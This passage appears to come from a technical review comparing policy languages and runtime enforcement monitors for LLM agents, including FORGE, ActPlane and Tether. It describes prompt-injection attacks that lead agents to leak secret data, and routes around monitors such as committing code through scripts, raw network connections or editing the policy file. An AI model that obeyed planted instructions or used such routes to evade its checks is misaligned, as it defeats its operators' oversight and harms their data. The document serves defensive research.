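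Researchers expressed the same rule, about professors' agents sending data to students, in Ponder, Rei and KAoS. Ponder had no general concept of communication, so they had to rewrite it as a rule about access to a resource, the communication channel. They found the result easy to read and close to runnable code. The Rei version was compact but difficult for people who do not know logic programming. The KAoS version was by far the longest, and its enforcement component would have to find the professors' agents, intercept any data they try to send to students and describe each attempt in the ontology's terms.

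Tonti and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ontologies had more advantages than drawbacks. An ontology lets people write rules at several levels of abstraction, add concepts while the system runs and ask questions the designers did not anticipate. Ponder came with a tool for detecting conflicts, but without an ontology it had trouble when rules described actions at different levels of detail.

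This conclusion rests on one worked example and the judgement of the researchers, several of whom developed KAoS. They did not measure how quickly people could write or understand the rules, and they hoped to do more formal analyses later. The three versions are also not equivalent. The Ponder and Rei versions check that the message contains a grade and that the student is one of the professor's own. The KAoS version checks neither, so it permits any approved, encrypted message from any professor to any student. A policy author could add the condition about grades to the class, but "their own students" is another relation that needs a variable. The omissions are easy to miss among the markup, which supports the complaint about readability.

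### Access control with XACML, Rego and Cedar

The most widely used policy languages come from access control. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, the Extensible Access Control Markup Language. Large organisations enforce security rules in many places, such as mail servers and remote-access gateways, and XACML lets them write a rule once instead of configuring each place. An XACML rule has a target, an optional condition and an effect, which is either "permit" or "deny". The format is wordy. The standard's simplest example, a policy that lets anyone with a company e-mail address do anything, takes 39 lines.

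Cedar's format is much shorter:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"agents",
  action == Action::"install",
  resource in Group::"managedMachines"
)
when { principal.department == resource.department };
```

The part in brackets is the scope, which specifies who may do what to which target. The last line adds a condition. Cedar can compare the two departments because it has variables for the actor ("principal"), the action, the target ("resource") and the context of the request. These are its only variables, so a rule can't search a company's records for an officer who has approved the installation. The application would have to find the approval and include it in the request.

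Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, gives policy writers more freedom. They can define their own variables and intermediate results, so a Rego rule could search those records if the application supplied them. Cedar has built-in support for groups within groups, but Cutler and colleagues had to use a graph-search function in Rego to establish that a user belonged to a team through another team.

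### How AgenticRei creates the duty to notify

When an agent in AgenticRei tries to install software, a component in the surrounding framework intercepts the request. It reduces the request to the agent, the action and the machine, and discards any credentials from issuers the policy does not trust. The decision point then looks for prohibitions and permissions that apply. It finds a permission to install software on managed machines, which carries a duty to notify the CISO. AgenticRei records the duty with a deadline, allows the installation and adds the text of the duty to the result that the agent receives. Messages between agents go through the same steps.

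If the machine is an employee's own laptop, no permission applies, and the decision point returns "default-deny" rather than "prohibit". The separate verdicts let an administrator see whether a rule prohibits the action or no rule permits it. In both cases the agent receives a message that it has violated the policy, and the language model can't override the verdict. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The attacker may still get the model to attempt a forbidden action, but the attempt fails.

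Joshi and colleagues write that the agent may install the software only if it accepts the duty. But their description of the prototype doesn't include this step, and the agent learns of the duty only when the installation is complete. The published rule also omits the deadline. If the deadline is set in the program code, a CISO who wants notice within an hour instead of a day would need a programmer to change it, and an external policy is supposed to make that unnecessary.

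A decision takes less than ten milliseconds, of which the query itself takes less than one. The engine is this fast because it works out the consequences of the ontology when it loads the rules, so each decision needs only a lookup. Language models take far longer to choose an action, so the engine would hardly slow agents down. These measurements are preliminary, and they exclude network delays because the engine and the program calling it ran on the same machine.

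The simulated credential checks are a more serious limit. The prototype compares the issuer's name with the names in the policy but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would pass. This undermines any rule that depends on somebody's approval, but does not affect the installation rule, which needs no credential.

### Do production engines lack duties?

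Joshi and colleagues say that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions, and that they know of no production engine in which a permission creates a duty. They are right about Cedar, but they overstate Rego's limits and are wrong about XACML.

In XACML, an author can attach an obligation to the rule that permits the installation. The decision point returns the obligation with the permission. The enforcement point, which carries out the decision, must refuse the installation unless it can interpret and fulfil the obligation. Later in their paper, Joshi and colleagues make the narrower and more accurate criticism that XACML places the obligation on the enforcement point instead of the agent and does not track it over time.

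XACML's arrangement may be better for a notice to the CISO, because the enforcement point can send it without relying on the agent. It works less well for duties that take time or judgement. An enforcement point can't explain a week later why the agent needed the software, but AgenticRei can give the agent that duty and raise an alarm if the week passes without a report.

Neither system settles what counts as fulfilling the duty. XACML defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what "notify" means. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a discussion on an OASIS mailing list, one contributor pointed out that a duty to send an e-mail could count as fulfilled when the message is queued, when it is sent, or when a signed acknowledgement comes back. Joshi and colleagues plan to use a signed receipt from the CISO's system as proof, but this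 is still in development.

Rego has no built-in concept of an obligation, but its rules can produce lists as well as yes-or-no answers. An author can therefore derive a duty from a permission:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "install"
  input.machine.managed
}

duties contains "notify CISO" if {
  allow
  input.action == "install"
}
```

When the engine permits an installation, the calling program can also read the list of duties. Rego handles "notify CISO" only as text, so the program has to pass it to the agent, set a deadline and check whether the agent complied.

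In Cedar, as with the robots' warning, an author has to turn the duty into a condition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"install", resource)
unless { context.noticeSent };
```

The agent must now notify the CISO before it installs anything. For a simple notice, this is arguably safer than a duty to notify afterwards, which the agent might neglect. Notifying first does not work if the notice has to report whether the installation succeeded. For that, the policy author could block an agent's next installation until it has reported on the last one. Joshi and colleagues concede that such workarounds exist, but point out that the policy author has to link the rules by hand. The application also has to keep the record of notices and supply it with each request.

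AgenticRei contributes less than Joshi and colleagues suggest. XACML and Rego can already attach a duty to a permission, and Ponder could attach one to the installation itself. Compared with the production engines, AgenticRei adds a component that tracks duties and a way to waive them with a separate rule.

| Language | Duties | Waivers | How one rule covers many things | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
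| Ponder | Yes, triggered by events | A condition on the duty | Groups of objects | Depends on the implementation |
| KAoS | Yes, but not enforced in the 2003 version | A separate rule | Ontology classes | Allow or refuse, as set for each group of agents |
| Rei, with AgenticRei | Yes, with tracking in AgenticRei | A separate rule | Ontology classes and variables | AgenticRei refuses |
| XACML | Attached to a decision, for the enforcement point to fulfil | A condition in the rule | Shared attributes | Returns "not applicable" |
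| Rego | Only as data for the calling program | A condition in the rule | Whatever the author's rules compute | The author sets a default |
| Cedar | No | No | Groups within groups | Refuses |

### The price of expressiveness

Cedar's restrictions make its rules easy to check. Suppose a solver is searching for a request that an old rule allows and a new rule refuses. It may return a case in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow such cycles, so the result is a false alarm. Adding a formula that rules out cycles among all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, and the solver might run out of time or give no answer. The checking tool instead rules out cycles only among the teams and other entities that a rule can refer to, which is enough for a correct answer. Their number is limited, and the tool can list them from the rule's text. If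 Cedar allowed general loops or recursive rules, the number of entities might depend on the data, and the tool could not list them in advance.

The restrictions also speed up decisions. In Cutler and colleagues' tests on three example applications, Cedar evaluated requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Because each rule's scope is separate from its conditions, the engine can also evaluate only the few rules that could apply. This made decisions 10 to 18 times faster in versions of the applications that created a separate rule for each grant of access. Cedar's designers chose the applications and wrote the Rego versions, so an experienced Rego author might narrow the gap.

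Duties are hard to support mainly because they involve time. *Specifying and Monitoring Obligations* points out that OWL has no operators for time and that its open-world assumption makes a missed deadline hard to establish. AgenticRei avoids this problem by tracking deadlines in a separate component, but checks on the rules then can't cover the deadlines.

A policy language can include duties and still be decidable. *OWL-POLAR* (Sensoy, Norman and colleagues, 2012) presents a language based on OWL that includes permissions, prohibitions and obligations and keeps reasoning about them decidable. Its design suggests that rule writers can have both duties and reliable checks if the language restricts what else a rule may contain.

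Policies also take more effort to write in a more expressive language. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, permission to read a public document in Rei requires the policy writer to declare the action, a variable for the actor, a constraint and a policy that contains the permission. Cedar needs one statement for this, though Joshi and colleagues maintain that a basic permission in Rei is no more complex than in Rego or Cedar. An organisation whose rules are nearly all permissions and prohibitions could avoid the extra work by keeping those in a simple language and handling its few duties in a separate component. OASIS has specified such a component for XACML, to work out obligations separately from the access decision.

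## Enforcing rules outside the agent

A written rule restrains an agent only if something outside the agent checks each action before it takes effect. An enforcement point intercepts the action, a decision point reaches a verdict, and the enforcement point carries it out. In 2026, several research groups built monitors of this kind for agents that run on language models. They measured how many forbidden actions the monitors stopped and how much legitimate work they prevented.

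### One decision, step by step

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE. Suppose an office assistant running under FORGE has read some documents and is about to e-mail a summary. Its language model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, a recipient and a text, for the surrounding program to carry out. FORGE's enforcement point, a wrapper around the function that runs the tools, suspends the call.

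FORGE then gathers facts about the action, the identity behind it and its history. The action facts include the tool and the recipient. The identity facts, which cover the user the agent works for and that user's roles, come from a certificate or login token. The decision point verifies the certificate or token itself, so the agent's program can't simply claim to act for someone else. The history consists of the messages, tool calls and documents that may have influenced the e-mail. FORGE records events while the agents keep working, so the decision point waits until the record includes everything that led up to the call.

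The decision point evaluates the policy against these facts. If any rule denies the e-mail, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule denies it and at least one allows it, the e-mail goes out. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the operator's default. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and often a suggestion, such as getting approval first. It can then try something else. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds including the round trip to the agent's program.

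### What a guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues assume nothing about the model's reasoning. The model may misread the task or follow instructions that an outsider planted in a document. FORGE therefore guarantees only that actions the policy denies do not take effect, and this guarantee holds only under four conditions.

For external rules to work, every relevant action must pass through an enforcement point. FORGE covers the tool-running functions of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but code that opens a raw network connection bypasses its checks. The rules also depend on an accurate record of the facts. If the record omits that the agent read a secret file, a rule about secrets has no effect. Some facts are only estimates, as in one deployment of FORGE where a language model judges whether a reply about somebody's availability reveals the reason.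 The monitor applies that judgement every time, but if the model misses a hint at a doctor's appointment, the reply is still sent.

The policy must express what people intended, because the monitor enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor, its records or the policy. An agent with permission to edit any file on the machine might edit the policy file, so Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that permit such actions.

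### Why blocking can't produce a required action

Even if all four conditions hold, a monitor that can only block has a limit. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. The monitor can't see the future, and it can't see what the program would have done in other circumstances. It must therefore judge each run by itself, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Let P be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] the first i steps of σ. Every policy that such a monitor can enforce satisfies this condition:

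If σ ∉ P, then there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

In other words, every bad run contains a point after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable. Policies of this form, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After a read, it stops the program the next time the program tries to send a message. Monitors can also enforce access rules that depend on past events (Basin, 2012).

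An agent that has neglected its duty to notify the CISO after installing software could still send the notice at its next step, however long it has waited, so the monitor can never reject the run. Schneider makes the same argument about a promise that nobody will wait forever for a shared resource. A maximum waiting time turns that promise into a safety property, because a violation then happens at a definite moment. A deadline does the same for the notice. But halting the agent at the deadline doesn't notify anyone, and the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing as it can stop an e-mail from being sent.

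Obligations therefore need other mechanisms: a record of open duties, a deadline for each, an alarm when a deadline passes, and a person who has to respond. AgenticRei provides the deadlines and the alarm. FORGE has no built-in representation of time, and Palumbo and colleagues leave duties with deadlines to future work. A monitor that can take actions as well as block them could send the CISO's notice itself, as an XACML enforcement point can.

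A policy author can also make the duty a condition of something the agent will do later. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. The agent may not publish code until every recent edit has passed security scans run after that edit. In one scenario, the agent wrote code with a security hole and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt, so the agent ran the scanner, which found the hole, and the agent repaired it. FORGE doesn't force the agent to scan, so an agent that publishes nothing can skip the scan. This does little harm because people can still review unpublished code. A duty such as reporting an accident is harder to enforce this way, because there may be no later action to block.

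Schneider's analysis also limits how a monitor can enforce rules about secrets. A message reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different message. A monitor observes only one run, so it can't enforce this rule exactly and has to use a stricter one that also blocks some harmless messages. Refusing every action would protect every secret but would be useless, so the practical problem is to find a stricter rule that blocks few harmless messages.

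### How FORGE tracks influence

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, in which an attacker has planted instructions to send out company data. The agent reads the document, opens an internal file that contains secrets, and then tries to e-mail an outside address. Agents routinely read internal files and send e-mails, so a monitor cannot detect the attack from the e-mail request alone and must also track what the agent read beforehand.

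FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's reply may depend on everything in the conversation it received, so every message in that conversation gets an arrow to the reply. An extra arrow may make FORGE refuse a harmless action, and a missing one may let a harmful action through. Even if one agent read a document just before another sent an e-mail, FORGE treats the document as a possible influence on the e-mail only if a chain of arrows connects them.

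The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. With slightly simplified names, the rule against leaking secrets is:

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Tainted(earlier).

Secret(e)  :- Sensitive(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Secret(earlier).

Deny(a)    :- SendsOutside(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. This definition is recursive, so the label follows the data through any number of messages, files and agents. Secrets are tracked the same way. In the example, the e-mail depends on both the supplier's document and the secret internal file, and its recipient is outside the company, so FORGE blocks it. The agent could still e-mail the summary to a colleague, or write to the supplier if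 it had not opened the secret file.

Recursion prevents the general comparison of policies that Cedar allows, but a decision about a single action always finishes, in time polynomial in the number of facts. A monitor needs this guarantee more than it needs policy comparison, because the agent has to wait for each decision.

### What FORGE stopped and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on a GPT-4.1-mini agent in a small simulated office. Without FORGE, an attack got the agent to send out top-secret merger plans in all five trials, despite written instructions not to leak data. With FORGE, the attack failed in all five, and the agent still completed a harmless e-mail task every time. The mean time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because refusals led to further calls to the model. The experiment confirms that the rule works as designed, but five trials of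 one attack are weak evidence that it would stop others.

Another test used MALADE, a drug-safety system in which five GPT-4.1 agents search American drug labels for links between medicines and health outcomes. The agent that queries the label database needs new approval for each session. In 15 trials without FORGE, it made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE, the monitor blocked all 40 attempts, and the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The labels are public, and the refusal message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until the request succeeded. The test therefore shows that agents can recover from a refusal and follow an approval procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure protected anything sensitive.

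On τ²-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers under a company's written rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the agents had the written rules in their prompts, and in half the runs FORGE also enforced a Datalog version. With FORGE, average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Claude improved from 78.5% to 86.0% and GPT-5.2 from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On retail tasks the average rose only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

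This benchmark scores agents mainly on whether the company's database ends up correct, so an agent can break the rules and still succeed. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules forbid, and 13 of those runs still earned full marks. A monitor could therefore improve compliance without improving the score.

FORGE had its largest cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. Palumbo and colleagues used a GPT-4o agent and repeated the user's request to it after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence. They compared this agent with three versions that each added a further defence:

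| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, checking where each target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, checking the agent's whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The policy in the last row blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, so reading a single web page can prevent most of the agent's useful work. The policy above it checks whether the user asked for this kind of action, and whether the address or file came from the user or another trusted source. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and blocks the agent from deleting any other. These checks nearly double the number of completed tasks with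 about the same protection.

FORGE had blocked most of the remaining attacks that the benchmark counted as successful under this policy. Excluding these, the success rate was 0.2%. In the other attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE could not have stopped because it checks tool calls, not the text of answers.

Still, FORGE reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by about 21 percentage points. It refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed only 36 of these. On the airline tasks, agents succeeded in 52 of the 68 runs with a refusal. The difference is probably because an airline agent usually had a real mistake to correct, whereas nobody was attacking in the ordinary AgentDojo runs, so many refusals there must have stopped legitimate work. An organisation that could tolerate a 3.1%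 attack rate might reasonably prefer the simpler tool filter.

### Comparing only the tasks with a blocked action

FORGE can improve an agent's result only by blocking an action, so Palumbo and colleagues also looked separately at the tasks where it did. Across three models and 50 airline tasks, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 model-task pairs. The success rate in those pairs rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other 117 pairs, the success rate was 84.8% with and without FORGE. The overall gain of 6.8 points therefore comes from the 22% of pairs where it blocked an action (0.22 × 31.1 ≈ 6.8).

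This comparison shows where the gain arose, which supports the claim that blocking caused it. However, the 31-point figure does not predict the gain on other work, because nobody knows which tasks belong to the group until FORGE has run, and a company whose agents seldom attempt violations would gain much less.

The comparison also helps to explain Gemini's decline. FORGE blocked Gemini on only two airline tasks, and Gemini's success on those rose. The decline came from the 48 tasks on which FORGE blocked nothing, so refusals can't have caused it, and chance is the most likely explanation. Chance can also make a monitor look more effective than it is. The share of airline tasks that GPT-5.2 completed in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62% with FORGE, and about 8 of those 28 points came from tasks without a blocked action. Some of those 8 points may be due to how the tasks were sorted,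 which used only the runs with FORGE. If GPT-5.2 broke a rule without FORGE but happened not to attempt the violation with it, the task counts as one where FORGE blocked nothing.

### Four small checks on the same airline tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a much simpler monitor on the airline tasks. They wrote four short programs, called gates, that don't keep a graph or call a model. Before a tool call runs, the gates inspect it and the current database. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers.

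The benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the airline's rules. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so nothing alerted the agent or an operator. With the gates, a GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%, when Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

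They also checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly, a precision of 5%. In a test with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it. A rule that always gives the same verdict can repeat the same mistake, and the overall gain of 12 points would have hidden this.

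A monitor should get its facts from a reliable source, because customers may lie. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, because the gate reads the booking record and ignores the customer's story. Agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

If a gate crashes, it lets the call through, so the guarantee no longer holds. AgenticRei blocks the call instead. The gates also can't make an agent recover. In all five runs of one task, the agent repeated the forbidden call until it failed.

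Reddy and colleagues report that the gain depended on the choice of tasks. It was 12.4 points on all 50 tasks, 19.2 on the 26 where a gate blocked something, and 30.0 on eight selected for this kind of failure. The gates did not help on a sample of retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same airline tasks, and did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

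GPT-5.2's gain is in the same range as the gain with FORGE, although the two experiments used different simulated customers. For rules that depend on the current state of a booking, a few lines of code may provide much of the benefit. The gates would not stop the leak in FORGE's example, because no database lists which documents influenced an e-mail.

### Below the tool call

A programming agent can unintentionally bypass checks on its tool calls. Suppose a rule forbids it to commit code (record changes in the project's history) before running the tests. A monitor can search the agent's tool calls for `git commit`. But if the agent runs a script it wrote that commits code, the tool call contains only the command to run the script, so the monitor does not detect the commit.

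*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moved enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or use the network, so ActPlane also covers whatever the script starts. For the rule about tests, it records when the agent last changed the code and when the tests last passed, and it kills the commit if the change came later. A rule can block an action, kill the process responsible or only notify the agent. Notification suits duties such as updating documentation after a change. ActPlane slowed an agent's recorded work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

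To find out what such a system would have to enforce, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to programming agents, and found 1,361 policies in them. ActPlane could enforce 607 of these, or 45%. Most of the rest concern the contents of files, or things like tone and reasoning. Nearly three quarters of the policies that a computer system could observe depend on context. For example, "run the tests" means a different command in each project. ActPlane therefore lets an agent write rules for itself and its sub-agents while it works. These rules can add to the restrictions that people loaded beforehand, but can't weaken them.

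Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other monitors on 190 short recorded episodes based on 38 of these policies. After the monitor responded, the model Qwen3.6-27B continued each episode. The outcome was right if the agent corrected a violation or finished permitted work without interference. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% to 53.7% for the other monitors. Monitors that watched only tool calls missed nearly all the violations hidden inside other programs.

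The best alternative was ActPlane with the reasons removed from its refusals. It detected violations almost as often as the full version, 75.4% against 77.2%, but the agent went on to comply after only 31.4% of detections, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason. However, the full version wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 permitted episodes, while the version without reasons wrongly stopped one. Zheng and colleagues trace 17 of the 18 to rules that a model had written too broadly.

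On a separate set of 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. Some of the remaining harm consisted of ordinary messages or changes inside a database service that ActPlane doesn't observe. Its rules can also be too literal. For example, a rule against the program `git` doesn't cover a different program that does the same job.

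### Trying a command before it counts

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Google, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that handles commands with unpredictable effects. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a gateway. It watches what the command does, translates this into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes for real. Otherwise it discards them.

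In Tether's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because copying the inventory into the report also passed on its "sensitive" label. The label would still carry over if the agent first copied the data through several temporary files.

The policy and the decision point are written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working context if none was there at the start. These proofs address one condition for a guarantee, that the policy achieves what its authors intended. They do not cover the translation from a real command to simple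 actions, where a mistake would make the facts false. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated commands and with a hostile agent. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after they repaired the gaps it exposed.

On recorded work from two programming benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless episodes, or 4.7%. Many of these false alarms were edits to protected system files that the task had not called for, which a user might have wanted to be asked about. Others came from searches through every file on the machine, which open secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

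Sistla and colleagues also tested Auto Mode, in which Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code uses a language model to review proposed commands. With its standard settings, it caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless episodes. When they gave it Tether's policy as text, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, lower than Tether's, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts and could give different verdicts on the same episode.

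The perfect score excludes attacks that use databases or background processes, which Tether can block wholesale but can't yet analyse. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as harmful code in a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the episodes in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about meaning, which no formal monitor can make. They also refined their policy by running it on benchmark episodes and adjusting the rules that blocked too much, so its false-alarm rate on unfamiliar work could well be higher.

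### What vendors ship

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every request against external rules. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules are written in the policy language Cedar and kept outside the agent's code, so a company's security staff can change them without a programmer. Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks any request that no rule permits. Cedar has no obligations (rules that require an action), so customers have to handle those elsewhere.

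*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) describes a June 2026 change that lets these rules use the results of AWS's content filters, which look for harmful material and exposed personal data. AWS also logs every evaluation for auditors. It advertises "deterministic enforcement", but that describes only how a rule reaches a decision from the facts it is given. If a filter fails to recognise a customer's address, the rule will let the address through.

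Makers of programming agents offer checks closer to the agent. Zheng and colleagues say the hooks in Claude Code and the approval policies in OpenAI's Codex match patterns in tool calls. Their own version of this method scored 45.3% in the comparison with ActPlane, the lowest of the five systems. Microsoft has outlined a broader architecture that connects written policies to runtime enforcement and to evidence for auditors, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026).

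Like research prototypes, the AWS gateway depends on intercepting every request an agent makes, because it checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent also has a command line and an open network connection, it can reach a service directly, and the customer has to block that route by other means.

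## Agents that reason about the rules they are given

An agent that meets its rules only through a monitor discovers a rule when the monitor blocks one of its actions, so it can work for an hour on a plan whose last step isn't allowed. A policy-aware agent reads the policy beforehand and plans with it. A self-driving car, for example, can choose a route that avoids a no-entry street before it sets off. It can also calculate what it would gain by ignoring the no-entry sign, and its designers have to decide whether it may act on that calculation.

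### Preventing violations or responding to them

In *SoK*, a set of slides on policy and governance, the computer scientist Munindar Singh distinguishes regimentation, which prevents bad behaviour, from regulation, which leaves it possible but discourages and corrects it. A locked gate regiments drivers, for example, while a speed camera regulates them. Singh considers regimentation suited to closed systems and regulation to open ones, whose members also act outside the system's control.

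Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* uses both prevention and sanctions in a design for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories share underwater vehicles, sensors and data. Software agents represent the participants. Inside the system, an interaction goes ahead only if somebody has authorised it, as in access control. But a researcher who has borrowed an instrument can change its firmware by hand or publish its data on an outside website. The project can't prevent these actions, so it prohibits them and attaches a sanction, such as a poor rating or expulsion.

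Regulation also allows justified violations. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher finds a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and tells the press without the other laboratories' agreement. This breaks a rule, but the project imposes no sanction because the warning protected public health. A system that blocked the message would have delayed the warning.

Some norms can't be regimented even in a closed system. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that when a norm concerns a physical state, software can only block forbidden commands. A building's controller could refuse every command to turn off the heating in winter, but the flats would still get too cold if the boiler failed.

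### Choosing whether to accept a norm

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) sorts agents by what they can do with norms. A norm-unaware agent depends on outside enforcement. A norm-aware agent can recognise a norm and decide whether to comply, based on its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help create and revise norms.

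Kagal's dissertation, *A Policy-Based Approach to Governing Autonomous Behavior in Distributed Environments*, lets an agent decide earlier, when it chooses whether to accept a norm. Kagal wanted agents to make their own decisions while the system as a whole still met its objectives. Kampik and colleagues give an example of how this could work. A vaccination centre publishes its roles and their duties in a form that programs can read. A patient's assistant agent reads them and decides whether to take on the role of patient assistant. If it does, it acquires a duty to give the centre access to the patient's medical data, which may conflict with the patient's privacy preferences.

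Consent works here because the patient wants something from the centre, and the centre can turn away an agent that rejects its terms. It works less well for rules that protect outsiders. Pedestrians, for example, have no agreement with a self-driving car, and they need it to stop whether or not it has accepted the rule.

### Strict rules, defeasible rules and compliance

An agent that plans with a policy has to work out which rules apply in each situation and whether an action would comply with them. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) introduced the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) for this. AOPL builds on answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules that describe what counts as a solution to a problem. A solver then searches for sets of facts that satisfy the rules. Each of these sets, called an answer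 set, is one solution, such as a plan.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, wrote traffic rules for a self-driving car in AOPL. Slightly simplified, four of their statements are:

```
r1: normally ¬permitted(drive(A, B, S))
        if speed_limit(A, B, M), S > M + 5, M < 55
r6: obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
r7: normally permitted(drive(A, B, S)) if green_light(A)
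prefer(r1, r7)
```

The action `drive(A, B, S)` means driving from A to B at speed S, and ¬ means "not". Rule r1 forbids the car to exceed a limit M by more than 5 mph where M is below 55. The word "normally" makes r1 and r7 defeasible, so they can have exceptions. Rule r6, which obliges the car to stop for pedestrians, is strict and has none. The last line gives r1 priority over r7, so a green light doesn't excuse speeding. A strict rule always overrides a conflicting defeasible rule.

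Calling a rule "strict" rather than "defeasible" means only that no other rule can set it aside. An agent can violate a strict rule as easily as a defeasible one.

The solver receives a program lp(P, σ), built from the policy P and the current situation σ. For a single action e, Tummala and Inclezan define three cases:

- e is strongly compliant if every answer set of lp(P, σ) contains permitted(e).
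- e is non-compliant if every answer set contains ¬permitted(e).
- e is underspecified if no answer set contains either.

If the car has a green light and the limit is 25 mph, driving on at 25 is strongly compliant because r7 permits it. Driving on at 35 is non-compliant because r1 applies and overrides r7. Driving at 25 along a street with no traffic light is underspecified because none of the four statements covers it. If the policy lacked the preference between r1 and r7, it would produce two answer sets for driving on at 35, one permitting it and one forbidding it, and the action would fit none of the definitions. Tummala and Inclezan assume that the policy contains no such ambiguity.

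The test for obligations is simpler. The agent complies if it does everything the policy obliges it to do in that situation and nothing the policy obliges it to avoid.

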